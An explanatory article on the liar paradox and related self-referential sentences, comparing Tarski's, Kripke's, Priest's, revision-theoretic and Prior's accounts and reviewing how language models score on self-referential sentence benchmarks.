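# How language models treat the liar paradox and other self-referential sentences

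## What kinds of self-referential sentence are there?

A liar sentence says of itself that it is false, as in "This sentence is false." Calling it either true or false leads to a contradiction, known as the liar paradox. The puzzle dates from the fourth century BCE, when Eubulides of Miletus asked whether a man who says that he is lying speaks truly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox*, specialists have never agreed on a solution. People can now put such sentences to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. How a model ought to reply depends on the sentence, because there are many other kinds of self-referential sentence and most behave quite differently from the liar.

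### Deriving the contradiction

The derivation needs one seemingly obvious principle about truth, which logicians call the T-schema. Alfred Tarski (1944) stated it in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*: X is true if, and only if, p. Here p stands for any sentence and X for a name of that sentence. For example, "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

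Now let L be the sentence "L is false". The T-schema gives:

"L is false" is true if and only if L is false.

But the sentence in quotation marks is L itself, so we can put its name there instead:

L is true if and only if L is false.

Let L be the sentence "L is false." If L is true, then what it states is the case, so L is false. If L is false, then what it states is again the case, so L is true. Therefore, if every sentence is either true or false, L is both.

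The liar paradox can arise without the word "this". Tarski derived the contradiction from a sentence he identified by its page and line in his own paper, where a reader could look and confirm that it was the sentence under discussion.

In classical logic, a single contradiction is enough to prove any sentence. If L is true, then "L is true or 1 + 1 = 3" is also true, since only one half needs to be true. But L is also not true, so the other half must be, and 1 + 1 = 3. The same argument works with any sentence in place of "1 + 1 = 3". Giving up the assumption that every sentence is true or false blocks this derivation, but the strengthened liar, "This sentence is not true", leads to a contradiction again.

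### The liar's relatives

The truth-teller, "This sentence is true", differs from the liar by one word but produces no contradiction. The T-schema yields only the trivial result that the sentence is true if and only if it is true. The sentence can consistently be either true or false, and no fact decides between the two. The philosopher Saul Kripke, in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), called such sentences ungrounded, meaning that the search for their truth value never arrives at a fact about anything other than truth.

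Self-reference alone does not make a sentence paradoxical. "This sentence has five words" is true, and "This sentence contains four words", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), is false. Kripke gave the name Jack to the sentence "Jack is short" and saw nothing wrong with it. These sentences are about their own length, which can be measured without first knowing whether they are true. "This sentence is not in Italian" is meaningful and true, although it has nearly the same structure as the liar. These examples count against a common first reaction to the liar, which is to call it meaningless because it refers to itself.

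A paradox can also arise without any sentence that refers to itself directly. Suppose the front of a postcard says "The sentence on the back is true", and the back says "The sentence on the front is false". If the front is true, then the back is true, which makes the front false. If the front is false, then the back is false, which makes the front true. People usually credit the card to the English mathematician Philip Jourdain, though Roy Sorensen has argued that the credit belongs to the Oxford librarian G. G. Berry. John Buridan had an equivalent pair of sentences in the fourteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) gives a version with two siblings, in which Max says that Agnes's claim is true and Agnes says that Max's claim is not true.

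Some sentences are paradoxical only if certain facts hold. Epimenides of Crete supposedly said that Cretans are always liars. If this means that everything any Cretan says is false, then a single true statement by another Cretan makes his claim simply false. But if every other Cretan statement is false, his is true if and only if it is false. A modern example is "It is raining, and this sentence is false", which is false on a dry day but equivalent to the liar sentence when it is raining.

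Kripke showed that ordinary statements can easily become paradoxical. Suppose Jones's only statement about Watergate is that most of Nixon's assertions about it are false, and Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. If Nixon's other assertions about Watergate are evenly split between true and false, then Jones's statement is true exactly when Nixon's remark about Jones is false. But Nixon's remark is true exactly when Jones's statement is true. Together they have produced the postcard paradox, though neither may know it. Kripke concluded that examining a sentence's form or meaning cannot filter out the paradoxical cases in advance, and he called ordinary statements about truth "risky".

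### Counting solutions

All of these cases fit a single format, which *Phantom Paradoxes* (Ji Ho Bae, 2026) uses to construct test problems for language models. Each statement has a variable, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The content of a statement becomes a rule, F, that computes its value from the values of the statements it mentions. An assignment of values is consistent when every statement has the value that its rule returns, written x = F(x). This is the T-schema as an equation, and it turns a question about paradox into a question about how many solutions the equation has.

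For the liar, the equation is x = 1 − x. Setting x to 0 gives 0 = 1 and setting it to 1 gives 1 = 0, so it has no solution. For the truth-teller, the equation is x = x, and both values work. "This sentence has five words" gives x = 1, because the rule does not depend on x. For the rain sentence, the equation is x = r(1 − x), where r is 1 if it is raining and 0 if it is dry. Epimenides's remark has the same equation, with r equal to 1 when all other Cretan utterances are false.

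| Statements | Equations | Circle of truth dependence? | Consistent assignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This sentence has five words" | x = 1 | No | One: true |
| "This sentence is false" | x = 1 − x | Yes | None |
| "This sentence is true" | x = x | Yes | Two: true, or false |
| The postcard | x = y, y = 1 − x | Yes | None |
| Two statements, each calling the other true | x = y, y = x | Yes | Two: both true, or both false |
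| Two statements, each calling the other false | x = 1 − y, y = 1 − x | Yes | Two: one true and the other false, either way round |
| "It is raining, and this sentence is false" | x = r(1 − x) | Yes | Dry: one (false). Rain: none |
| A: "B is true." B: "C is false." C: "A is false and B is true." | a = b, b = 1 − c, c = (1 − a)b | Yes | One: A and B true, C false |

The pairs in the table, which *Revisiting the Aerts-Broekaert-Smets quantum model of the liar paradox* (2026) also compares, are rings of statements in which each one calls the next true or false. The number of "false" links determines whether a ring is paradoxical, because each one flips a truth value carried around the ring. An even number of flips restores the starting value, so the ring has two solutions, one for each starting value. An odd number reverses it, so the ring has no solution. Bodanza (2020), in *On abstract F-systems*,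 treats rings in which every link is a "false", and there too those with an odd number of links are paradoxical. The contradiction comes from the whole ring rather than from any one statement, because, as Abramsky (2020) observes in *Contextuality* for liar rings of any length, removing any one of the equations leaves the rest with a solution.

It also follows that a simple ring never has exactly one solution. To have exactly one, a set of statements has to include a statement that mentions at least two others or combines claims in some other way. The last row of the table is Bae's example. A and B must have the same value, because A states only that B is true. C states that A is false and B is true, which is impossible if they have the same value, so C is false. B states that C is false, so B is true, and so is A. Yet someone who tried to find A's value by following the references would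 never finish, because A depends on B, B depends on C, and C depends on A and B. Bae compares this with the equation x = 2x − 3. Repeatedly substituting 2x − 3 for x never ends, although x = 3 is a solution.

Statements that refer to each other in a circle may have no consistent assignment of truth values, one, or several. Without a circle, a finite set of statements has exactly one once the outside facts are fixed. *Any theory that admits a Wigner's Friend type multi-agent paradox* (2025) explains that one can follow the references until they end, then work back to give each statement its value. An infinite set may have no consistent assignment even if no sentence in it refers back to an earlier one. The philosopher Stephen Yablo constructed an endless sequence of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are untrue. Suppose one of them is true. Then all the later ones are untrue,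 including the next. But the next sentence states only that the ones after it are untrue, and they are, so it is also true, which is a contradiction. Hence none of the sentences can be true. But then all the sentences after the first are untrue, which is what the first one states, so it would have to be true. Philosophers still argue over whether Yablo's sequence really avoids self-reference.

Finding the only consistent way to assign truth values to a set of sentences does not establish a fact about the world. Buridan paired "God exists" with "None of the sentences in this pair is true". If God does not exist, the second sentence behaves like the liar, so the only consistent assignment makes "God exists" true. This reverses the reasoning used for the rain sentence by treating the fact about the world as an unknown to solve for.

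Allowing truth values between 0 and 1 also makes a solution possible. The liar's equation then has the solution x = ½, and *The Liar and Related Paradoxes* proves that, under mild continuity conditions, every such system of equations has at least one solution. But this approach requires an explanation of what it means for a sentence to be half true.

### How a language model replies

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokeniser splitting "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through layers that mix in information from the preceding text. The output is a probability for every token that could come next. The software selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the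 reply is complete.

If a user demands a one-word answer to a puzzle about truth, the model has to work out the answer in the pass through its layers that produces that word. Reasoning models first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. Without written reasoning, the model answered "sugar cube" and then defended this line by line. With it, the model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. On Bae's three-statement circle, written steps let a model try all eight assignments of true and false one at a time. But the model may not do so, and chains of thought can be irrelevant or repetitive.

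The question format matters too. A forced-choice question allows only listed answers. If those are "true" and "false", a model can only answer a liar sentence wrongly, and its choice doesn't show whether it detected the paradox. Bae therefore offers four labels: TRUE, FALSE, INCONSISTENT for a system with no solution, and UNDERDETERMINED for one whose solutions give the statement in question different truth values. Even sensible options can affect how a model answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews evidence that models answer differently in forced choice than in free text, although researchers disagree about the direction of the effect. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) also found notable differences between ratings on a five-point scale and open-ended responses. These findings concern questions of opinion, and the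 effect may well be smaller where logic determines the answer, but results from a single format should still be treated with caution.

Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, on these activations to detect some property of the input. According to Keller and Eisenmann, Bürger and colleagues built a probe for truth by recording the activations of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, on true and false statements and training a linear classifier to separate the two groups. With activations from layer 12, it classified unambiguous test statements correctly 94% of the time. The direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate is called a truth direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that this direction depends considerably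 on the layer, and on whether the prompt asks the model to assess correctness.

High accuracy does not show that a probe has found truth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann showed earlier probes failed on simple negated statements. Those probes may have picked up other features that correlated with truth in the training data. A probe's score is even harder to interpret for a liar sentence, because a classifier trained only on true and false examples will still return one.

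### Why a truthful model needs a policy

The simplest rule for a truthful model is to call true statements true and false statements false. The model cannot follow this rule for the liar sentence, because calling it true implies that it is false, and vice versa. It can call the truth-teller either true or false without contradiction, but it would have no grounds for choosing one. So it needs a further policy for these sentences, such as explaining the paradox, replying that nothing determines whether the sentence is true, or declining to give a truth value.

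Similar problems arise outside logic puzzles. Bae points out that rules, policies and specifications can refer to one another in circles. Ordinary descriptions can also be neither true nor false without any circular reference. *Neither True nor False* (2026) uses sentences about groups of patients. If some patients improved after taking a drug and others did not, both "The patients improved" and "The patients didn't improve" seem wrong. A user can also make a statement's truth depend on the model's reply, as in "Your next answer will be no."

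A model has to apply any policy for paradoxes selectively. If it treated every self-referential sentence as a paradox, it would misjudge "This sentence has five words", which is true. A filter for phrases like "this sentence is false" would also fail, because it would miss the Jones and Nixon case, where the paradox comes from what two speakers say about each other.

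## What do theories of truth say about the liar and the truth-teller?

The liar sentence leads to a contradiction if we combine the T-schema, classical logic and a language in which its own sentences can be called true. Anyone who wants to avoid the contradiction, or to accept it, has to change at least one of these. Tarski gave up that kind of language. Kripke and the philosopher Graham Priest changed the logic, Kripke by allowing sentences that are neither true nor false and Priest by allowing sentences that are both. Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap turned the T-schema into a rule for revising guesses about which sentences are true, and Arthur Prior, following medieval logicians, put an extra condition on truth.

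### Tarski's hierarchy of languages

Tarski called a language semantically closed if it has names for its own sentences, a word "true" that applies to them, and every instance of the T-schema. Such a language is inconsistent if it obeys the ordinary laws of logic, because it contains the liar. Tarski would not consider changing those laws, so he rejected semantically closed languages. He separated the object language, which we talk about, from the metalanguage, in which we talk about it. The metalanguage includes the object language, names for all its sentences, and a truth predicate, which is an expression such as "is true" that attaches to those names. To discuss the truth of the metalanguage's own sentences, we need a further metalanguage, and so on without end.

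Tarski's undefinability theorem shows that no classical formal language capable of basic arithmetic can contain its own truth predicate. The proof begins by assigning a code number to every expression of the language and assuming that some formula True(x) holds of exactly the code numbers of the true sentences.

1. Some formulas have a blank for a number, as "x is even" does. Let d(n) be the code number of the sentence we get by taking the formula with code number n and writing n itself in the blank. Finding d(n) takes only arithmetic, so the language can express d.
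2. Take the formula "not True(d(x))" and call its code number k.
3. Write k in its blank. The result is the sentence "not True(d(k))". Call it L.
4. By the definition of d, the code number of L is d(k). So L states that the sentence with L's own code number is not true.
5. If True(x) works as we supposed, True(d(k)) holds if and only if L is true. But L is true if and only if True(d(k)) does not hold. This is a contradiction, so there is no such formula.

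Logicians call this device diagonalisation. Kurt Gödel showed that it produces a self-referential sentence for any predicate, so Kripke considered such sentences as legitimate as arithmetic.

Numbering the levels removes the paradox, because no level contains the liar without a number and the numbered version is not paradoxical. Let level 0 be a language without the word "true", and let level 1 add the phrase "a true sentence of level 0". Then "This sentence is not a true sentence of level 0" belongs to level 1, because level 0 lacks the phrase. So it is not a true sentence of level 0, which makes it true at level 1. The corresponding truth-teller, "This sentence is a true sentence of level 0", is false.

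The hierarchy has serious drawbacks as a theory of English, which has only one word "true". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even "It is true that it is true that 2 + 2 = 4" would need two different truth predicates. A defender of the hierarchy must also rule out the phrase "true at some level", since it would bring back the liar paradox.

In a harder example from Kripke, John Dean, Nixon's White House counsel, says that all of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false, and Nixon says that everything Dean says about Watergate is false. Each man means to include the other's remark, so each remark would have to be at a higher level than the other. Yet we can often work out who is right without knowing any levels. If Dean has said one true thing about Watergate, Nixon's remark is false. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate is also false, Dean's remark is true.

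Tarski might not have minded this, because he thought that everyday language lacks an exact structure, so we cannot even ask precisely whether it is consistent. But a language model has to reply in English, where users can write the liar sentence.

### Kripke's construction

Kripke kept a single word "true" and allowed some sentences to lack a truth value. He thought of a sentence as an attempt to make a statement, and held that the attempt can fail even when the sentence is meaningful. He imagined teaching the word "true" to someone who doesn't know it. The learner is told to call a sentence true when they would assert the sentence itself, and to deny that it is true when they would deny the sentence itself. A learner who knows that snow is white can call "Snow is white" true, then call "'Snow is white' is true" true, and so on.

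Longer sentences need rules for "not", "and" and "or" that still work when a part has no value yet. Kripke mainly used those of the logician Stephen Kleene, known as strong Kleene logic:

| P | Q | not P | P and Q | P or Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| true | unknown | false | unknown | true |
| false | true | true | false | true |
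| false | false | true | false | false |
| false | unknown | true | false | unknown |
| unknown | true | unknown | unknown | true |
| unknown | false | unknown | false | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

A part with no truth value leaves the whole sentence without one only if that part could affect the result. "Snow is white, or the liar is true" is true because an "or" sentence needs only one true part. Kripke insisted that having no truth value is not a third truth value, which separates his theory from those that give the liar a degree of truth such as ½.

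We start with five sentences whose truth values are all unknown. In each round, we recompute every sentence's value. "X is true" gets the value X had in the previous round, and "X is false" gets the opposite value, or stays unknown if X was unknown.

| Sentence | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S: "Snow is white" | unknown | true | true | true | true |
| A: "S is true" | unknown | unknown | true | true | true |
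| B: "A is true, or B is false" | unknown | unknown | unknown | true | true |
| L: "L is false" | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| K: "K is true" | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

We can work out whether S is true just by looking at some snow. We can then work out A from S, and B from A. B also calls itself false, but its first half is enough to make it true. The liar L and the truth-teller K never get a truth value, because we would need to know the value of each one before we could work it out.

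Once a sentence becomes true or false, it stays that way. Under the Kleene table, filling in an unknown part can turn an unknown result into true or false, but it can't change a result that is already true or false. So for a finite set of sentences, the process must eventually reach a round that changes nothing. Kripke applied the process to every sentence of an infinite language, where it may not finish after any finite number of rounds. If it doesn't, we pool all the values assigned so far and continue. The process must still stop eventually, because otherwise it would run out of new sentences to settle.

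The stopping point is called the least fixed point. It is a fixed point because another round would not change it, and it is the least because every other fixed point includes all of its truth values. In any fixed point, a sentence X and the sentence "X is true" have the same status. Kripke's exact definition is that a sentence is grounded if it has a truth value in the least fixed point. S, A and B are grounded, and L and K are not.

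The liar, L, and the truth-teller, K, behave differently if we begin the process with one of them already marked true or false. If we start with K marked true and everything else unknown, K stays true in every round, and we reach another fixed point. If we start with K marked false, it stays false. But if we mark L true, the next round makes it false, and vice versa. As the logician Melvin Fitting puts it, the truth-teller is true in some fixed points, false in some and without a value in others, while the liar has no classical value in any. Kripke called a sentence paradoxical if it has no truth value in any fixed point, so the liar is paradoxical and the truth-teller is merely ungrounded.

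Some ungrounded sentences are less arbitrary than the truth-teller. Kripke's example is a sentence stating that either it or its negation is true. It has no value in the least fixed point, but some fixed points make it true and none makes it false. Bae's circle of three statements is similar. All three stay unknown if they start unknown, but the only fixed point that gives them any values makes A and B true and C false, which is the solution we found by reasoning. Kripke did not firmly recommend any fixed point as the best representation of ordinary truth, so his theory supports both "ungrounded" and "A is true" as descriptions of that circle.

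The main logical drawback is that some apparent truisms are not true. "L or not L" has no truth value, and neither does "if L then L" when "if P then Q" means "not P or Q". Strong Kleene logic has valid inferences but no logical truths. The T-schema is also affected, since "L is true if and only if L" has no truth value, although its two sides never differ. Kripke noted that his construction also works with Bas van Fraassen's supervaluations, a scheme on which every classical logical truth stays true. Oddly, "K or not K" is then true although neither "K" nor "not K" is true.

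### The strengthened liar, and rejecting without negating

In Kripke's construction the strengthened liar, "This sentence is not true", stays unknown, just as the simple liar does. Since the construction never makes the sentence true, we would describe this outcome by saying that the sentence is not true. But that is what the sentence states, so it seems to be true after all.

Calling the liar sentence meaningless leads to a new paradox, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as "This sentence is either false or meaningless." If this sentence is true, it is false or meaningless, and so not true. If it is not true, it must be false or meaningless, which makes it true. Philosophers call this pattern, in which the term meant to solve a paradox can be used to construct a new one, revenge.

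Kripke admitted that we can call the liar "not true" only in a metalanguage, when we reflect on the process that gave "true" its meaning. He wrote that the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" was still around.

Even calling the liar "neither true nor false" leads to a contradiction if the claim is made in the liar's own language. Let L now be the strengthened liar, "L is not true". "L is not false" means that the negation of L is not true. Since a sentence and the claim that it is true always have the same status, this amounts to "not not-L", which is equivalent to L. So "L is neither true nor false" is equivalent to L. But L is also equivalent to its own negation, so "L is both true and false" is equivalent to L too. A gap theorist who asserts "neither" has therefore also asserted "both" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

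One way to avoid the paradox is to reject claims about L instead of asserting them. Rejecting a sentence means refusing to accept it, which is different from accepting its negation. A gap theorist can therefore reject both L and not-L without asserting anything that leads back to the paradox. In speech, a denial can express this rejection.

Smiley and Priest (1993), in *Can Contradictions Be True?*, disagreed about whether rejecting a sentence differs from accepting its negation. Timothy Smiley defended the classical view, on which anyone who rejects a sentence as untrue is committed to its negation. He agreed that we sometimes reject a sentence without accepting its negation, but put this down to lack of evidence. For example, someone may refuse to accept either that the number of stars is even or that it is odd, while being sure that one of the two is true. Someone who thinks the liar is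 neither true nor false needs a stronger kind of refusal, since more evidence would not help with the liar. Priest replied that truth-value gaps are a counterexample to Smiley's rule. If we had good evidence that a sentence was neither true nor false, we should reject it without accepting its negation. The reply seems right, although it will not persuade anyone who doubts that there are gaps.

The distinction is hard to hear in English because "not" can express either one. In Smiley's example "His re-election is not possible, it's certain", the speaker objects to the word "possible" but doesn't believe that re-election is impossible. Smiley's solution was that the liar malfunctions and expresses nothing, and that we can use this objecting kind of "not" to say that it is not true. Priest answered that we can object in this way even to a true utterance, so the objection doesn't convey that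 the liar is not true.

Rejection is also limited, because a gap theorist can reject every wrong answer about the liar and still be unable to state the right one. Rejection is something a person does with a whole sentence, so it cannot appear inside a longer one. For example, "If the liar is not true, then Kripke was right" needs an ordinary negation.

Other gap theorists try to state the liar's status. Kripke described a variant that "closes off" the construction by making "X is true" false whenever X is not one of the true sentences. "The strengthened liar is not true" then becomes a truth that we can assert. But it is also the strengthened liar itself, so we assert a sentence and add that it is not true. Hartry Field instead adds a series of ever stronger "determinately" operators, so that he can call the liar not determinately true. He then needs the next operator in the series to classify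 "This sentence is not determinately true." Contextualists such as Charles Parsons and Tyler Burge hold that the context changes during the reasoning, so that the liar lacks a truth value in the context where someone first uses it but is true from the wider context in which we comment on it. They still have to explain why "true" should depend on context in sentences like the liar.

### Priest's true contradictions

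Priest accepts the derivation and its conclusion. He holds that the liar is both true and false, and that the mistake is to think that everything follows from a contradiction. The view that some contradictions are true is called dialetheism. In *The logic of paradox*, Priest (1979) supplied a logic for it, now called LP.

LP uses the same tables as strong Kleene logic, but its third value means "both true and false". In strong Kleene logic, a valid inference must lead from true premises to a true conclusion, whereas in LP it must lead from premises that are at least true, meaning "true" or "both", to a conclusion that is also at least true. "P or not P" is always at least true, so the law of excluded middle holds in LP.

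In LP, the proof that 1 + 1 = 3 fails at its last step. The proof starts with L, which is both true and false, and infers "L is true or 1 + 1 = 3". That sentence is at least true, because its first half is. The last step uses the fact that L is not true to rule out the first half, leaving 1 + 1 = 3. But L is also true, so this step goes from premises that are at least true to a conclusion that is only false. The general rule, "P or Q; not P; therefore Q", is therefore invalid in LP. This is a loss, because people use that rule all the time. Priest answers that it remains safe wherever the subject matter is consistent, which covers nearly everything people reason about.

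The strengthened liar poses no special problem for Priest, who calls it both true and untrue. Like the gap theorist, he distinguishes rejecting a sentence from accepting its negation, but he uses the distinction in the opposite direction, accepting the liar's negation without rejecting the liar. When he says that a sentence is false, he has not ruled out that it is also true. To rule that out, he has to deny the sentence.

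Smiley proposed "This sentence is false only" as a liar sentence that would be harder for a glut theorist to accept. Priest derived that it is both true and not true, and accepted that as one more contradiction. Smiley then recast the argument using the mathematical apparatus in Priest's book, in which every sentence has exactly one of three values: true only, false only, or both. In that apparatus, the same sentence lets us prove 1 = 0, and with it every other statement. Priest's preferred repair was to drop the assumption that each sentence has a single value and let it relate to truth, to falsity, or to both. The repair seems to work, but a glut theorist has to avoid some ordinary mathematical habits even when describing the theory.

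The reason for calling the liar both true and false is that we can derive a contradiction from it, which we can't do with the truth-teller. Priest also argues that there are no truth-value gaps, so the truth-teller should have at least one truth value, but his argument doesn't determine which.

### Curry's sentence

Haskell Curry discovered a paradox that is more troublesome for glut theorists. Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then 1 + 1 = 3."

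1. Suppose that C is true.
2. Then what C states is the case: if C is true, then 1 + 1 = 3.
3. Since we are supposing that C is true, 1 + 1 = 3.
4. So we have shown, without any supposition, that if C is true, then 1 + 1 = 3.
5. This is what C states, so C is true.
6. From steps 4 and 5, 1 + 1 = 3.

The argument doesn't use "not" or "false", and none of its steps is a contradiction. Calling C both true and false doesn't help either, because if C is even partly true, step 6 takes us from a true "if" sentence and its true condition to 1 + 1 = 3.

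A glut theorist can reply by reading "if P then Q" as "not P or Q". C can then safely be both true and false, because in LP we cannot infer Q from P and "not P or Q". But an "if" that does not allow this inference is a poor match for the one we use. If the glut theorist adopts a stronger "if" that does allow it, C cannot be both true and false, and the argument has to be blocked somewhere else. One candidate is the supposition in step 1, which the argument uses to reach step 2 and again to reach step 3. In some logics, using a supposition twice is different from using it once, so the argument does not establish step 4.

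Either reply may work, but the second treats C differently from the liar. Critics count this as revenge, and it fits poorly with one of Priest's arguments for dialetheism, that it solves a whole family of paradoxes in the same way. Gap theorists who use Kripke's construction have less to do here. For them C stays unknown, which requires a weak "if" that they have already accepted.

### Gupta and Belnap's revision theory

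The revision theory of truth keeps exactly two truth values and models how people reason about the liar: if it's true, it's false, but then it's true, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth*, Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta arrived at the theory independently, and Gupta and Belnap's 1993 book is the standard account.

We start by guessing the truth value of every sentence. We then use the T-schema to work out what each value would be if the guess were right. These values become the next guess, which we revise in the same way. In terms of the equation x = F(x), we put the current values into F and use the output as the next values.

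| Sentence | First guess | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This sentence is false" | false | true | false | true |
| "This sentence is true" | true | true | true | true |
| "This sentence is true" | false | false | false | false |
| "This sentence has five words" | false | true | true | true |

*The Revision Theory of Truth* calls the liar unstable because its truth value flips at every stage of revision. The truth-teller keeps whatever value it had in the first guess, so it is stable but arbitrary. "This sentence has five words" becomes true at the first revision and stays true whatever we guessed, which makes it categorically true. The theory thus distinguishes the liar from the truth-teller while keeping every law of classical logic.

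Revision does less well with Bae's circle. If we guess the solution, that A and B are true and C is false, revision changes nothing. But from each of the seven other possible guesses, the values end up cycling through three states and never reach the solution. So revising guesses is a poor method for finding a consistent assignment, even when there is exactly one.

Gupta and Belnap's theory also doesn't settle whether the liar is true; it only describes how the sentence's value behaves. It then faces the revenge sentence "This sentence is not stably true." If we call that sentence unstable, then it is not stably true, which is what it states. The theory can describe instability from outside the language, but that means relying on a metalanguage, as Kripke had to.

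### Prior and the sentence that asserts its own truth

In the fourteenth century, Buridan held for a time that every sentence asserts that it is true, in addition to what it obviously states. Arthur Prior, a logician from New Zealand, revived the idea in the twentieth century. On this view, the liar asserts both that it is false and that it is true. It can't be both, so the liar is false.

If the liar is false, then things are as it states, which would normally make it true and restart the paradox. But a sentence is now true only if everything it asserts is the case, and the liar also asserts its own truth, which is not the case. To add this condition to the equations for truth values, we multiply the right-hand side by x. The liar's equation, x = 1 − x, becomes x = (1 − x)x, whose only solution is x = 0. The strengthened liar has the same equation and solution. Buridan's pair of sentences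 also no longer proves that God exists, because "None of the sentences in this pair is true" is now false whether God exists or not.

This answer is appealingly ordinary, but it breaks the T-schema. On this view, the liar is false, so a bystander who says "The liar is false" speaks truly, yet the liar itself is not true even though it has the same content. Two people can therefore use the same words about the same sentence and differ in whether they speak truly.

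The extra condition creates a second difficulty. "Snow is white" used to have the equation x = 1. With the condition added, the equation becomes x = 1·x, which has both 0 and 1 as solutions, so every ordinary true sentence becomes something like a truth-teller. To get the right result, a defender has to add that a sentence is true whenever its ordinary content holds and calling it true leads to no contradiction. This settles the value of "Snow is white" but not that of the truth-teller, whose ordinary content is just that it is true.

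### The verdicts side by side

| Theory | "This sentence is false" | "This sentence is true" | "This sentence is not true" | "This sentence has five words" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarski | Cannot occur without a level | Cannot occur without a level | Cannot occur without a level | True |
| Kripke, least fixed point | No truth value, and could not have one | No truth value, but could have either | No truth value, though the language cannot express this | True |
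| Kripke, closed off | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false | Not true, though we can assert it | True |
| Priest | Both true and false | Silent | Both true and untrue | True |
| Gupta and Belnap | Unstable | Keeps the value of the first guess | Unstable | True |
| Prior | False | Silent | False | True, with an added rule |

Worked-out theories support calling the liar "neither", "both", "unstable" or "false", so a test that accepts only one of these labels takes a side in a philosophical dispute. On some theories, a model can answer correctly even when it must choose between "true" and "false". For Prior the right answer is "false", and for Priest either answer is correct but incomplete. The label matters less than whether the model's later statements are consistent with it. If a model says that the strengthened liar is neither true nor false, and concludes that it is therefore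 not true, it should explain why it has not just asserted the sentence.

Some replies are wrong on all of these theories. None of the theories makes the simple liar true without also making it false, and none lets us conclude from it that 1 + 1 = 3. Nobody in this debate thinks that the truth-teller leads to a contradiction, or that "This sentence has five words" is anything other than true. A reply can describe the liar without favoring any theory by stating that no assignment of exactly one of the values true and false fits both the sentence and the T-schema. Prior could agree with that too, since he gives up the T-schema.

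## How do models judge harmless and paradoxical self-reference?

A model that handles self-reference well should call "This sentence has five words" true and recognise that the liar sentence is a different case. In early 2024, models struggled even with harmless self-reference. Thrush, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *I am a Strange Dataset*, tested models on sentences that describe their own wording, such as how many words they contain or which word comes last. The dataset contains no paradoxes, and a careful reader can judge nearly every sentence true or false by inspecting it.

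### Sentences about their own wording

The word "is" correctly completes the sentence "The penultimate word in this sentence is". Adding any single word makes the existing "is" the penultimate word, so "The penultimate word in this sentence is is" is true, though it looks odd. "Sentence" is a tempting answer because it is the penultimate word of the unfinished sentence, but adding it makes the completed sentence false.

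Four experts wrote the 200 test examples, each with a beginning and two possible endings of equal length. One ending makes the finished sentence true. The other correctly describes the beginning alone but makes the finished sentence false. For example, "The number of words in this sentence is" has eight words, so the true ending is "nine" and the false one is "eight". A model that takes "this sentence" to mean the words it has read so far will choose the wrong ending every time.

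Thrush and colleagues set two tasks. In the generation task, the model is given only the beginning of a sentence, and it passes if it gives the true ending a higher probability than the false one. In the verification task, the model is given a finished sentence and must call it true or false. It earns half a point for each sentence of a pair that it judges correctly, so a model that always answers "True" scores 50%. A second way of scoring verification removes the effect of this bias by comparing how strongly the model favors "True" for the true sentence and for the false one. In a third version of verification, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

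| | Generation | Verification, after worked examples | Verification, comparing the pair | Verification, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 52.5% | 50% | 57.5% | 23.5% |
| Claude 2 | – | – | – | 52.75% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 53% | 61% | 51% |
| GPT-4 | – | 60.25% | 66% | 66% |
| People | – | 89.25% | 93% | – |

GPT-4 was the only model that clearly beat chance on every measure available for it. It has no generation score because OpenAI's interface did not provide enough of its probabilities. Llama 2 scored very low with written reasoning mostly because of the format of its answers, which received no credit if they contained both "true" and "false" or neither. The human scores come from paid online workers who had first passed a five-question test on similar sentences, so these workers may be better at the task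 than most people.

Some of GPT-4's mistakes were simple oversights. One sentence, which begins "Out out of of all all", doubles nearly all its words and states that every word in it is repeated. The last two words, "are repeated", appear only once, but GPT-4 answered that every word was repeated. In another case, GPT-4 reached the right answer through bad reasoning. The sentence states that the symbol "1" appears in it exactly "1 plus one times". This is true because the symbol appears twice. GPT-4 called the sentence true, but it had counted one symbol "1" and one word "one".

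These mistakes might have little to do with self-reference. To test this, Thrush and colleagues rewrote 95 of the examples so that "this sentence" became "the following sentence", and put the original sentence after it. The model then has to do the same counting, but no sentence it judges refers to itself. Most models still scored close to chance. GPT-4 did 12 percentage points better on the rewritten versions when given no worked examples. It also did better on them in the other four comparisons, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out chance. So self-reference may have made the task somewhat harder for GPT-4, but most models could not do the underlying task even without it.

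GPT-4's scores on different kinds of sentence support this. It scored between 53% and 56% on sentences that involve arithmetic or counting, and between 62% and 73% on sentences that depend on words like "all", "none" and "not". Thrush and colleagues suggest that tokens could partly explain the lower scores, because they may not match letters or words, but they did not test this. A model that misjudges "This sentence has five words" may correctly identify which sentence it is about but miscount the words.

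Among open models, average scores rose with size across all four sizes tested, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). With only four sizes, that order would occur by chance one time in 24.

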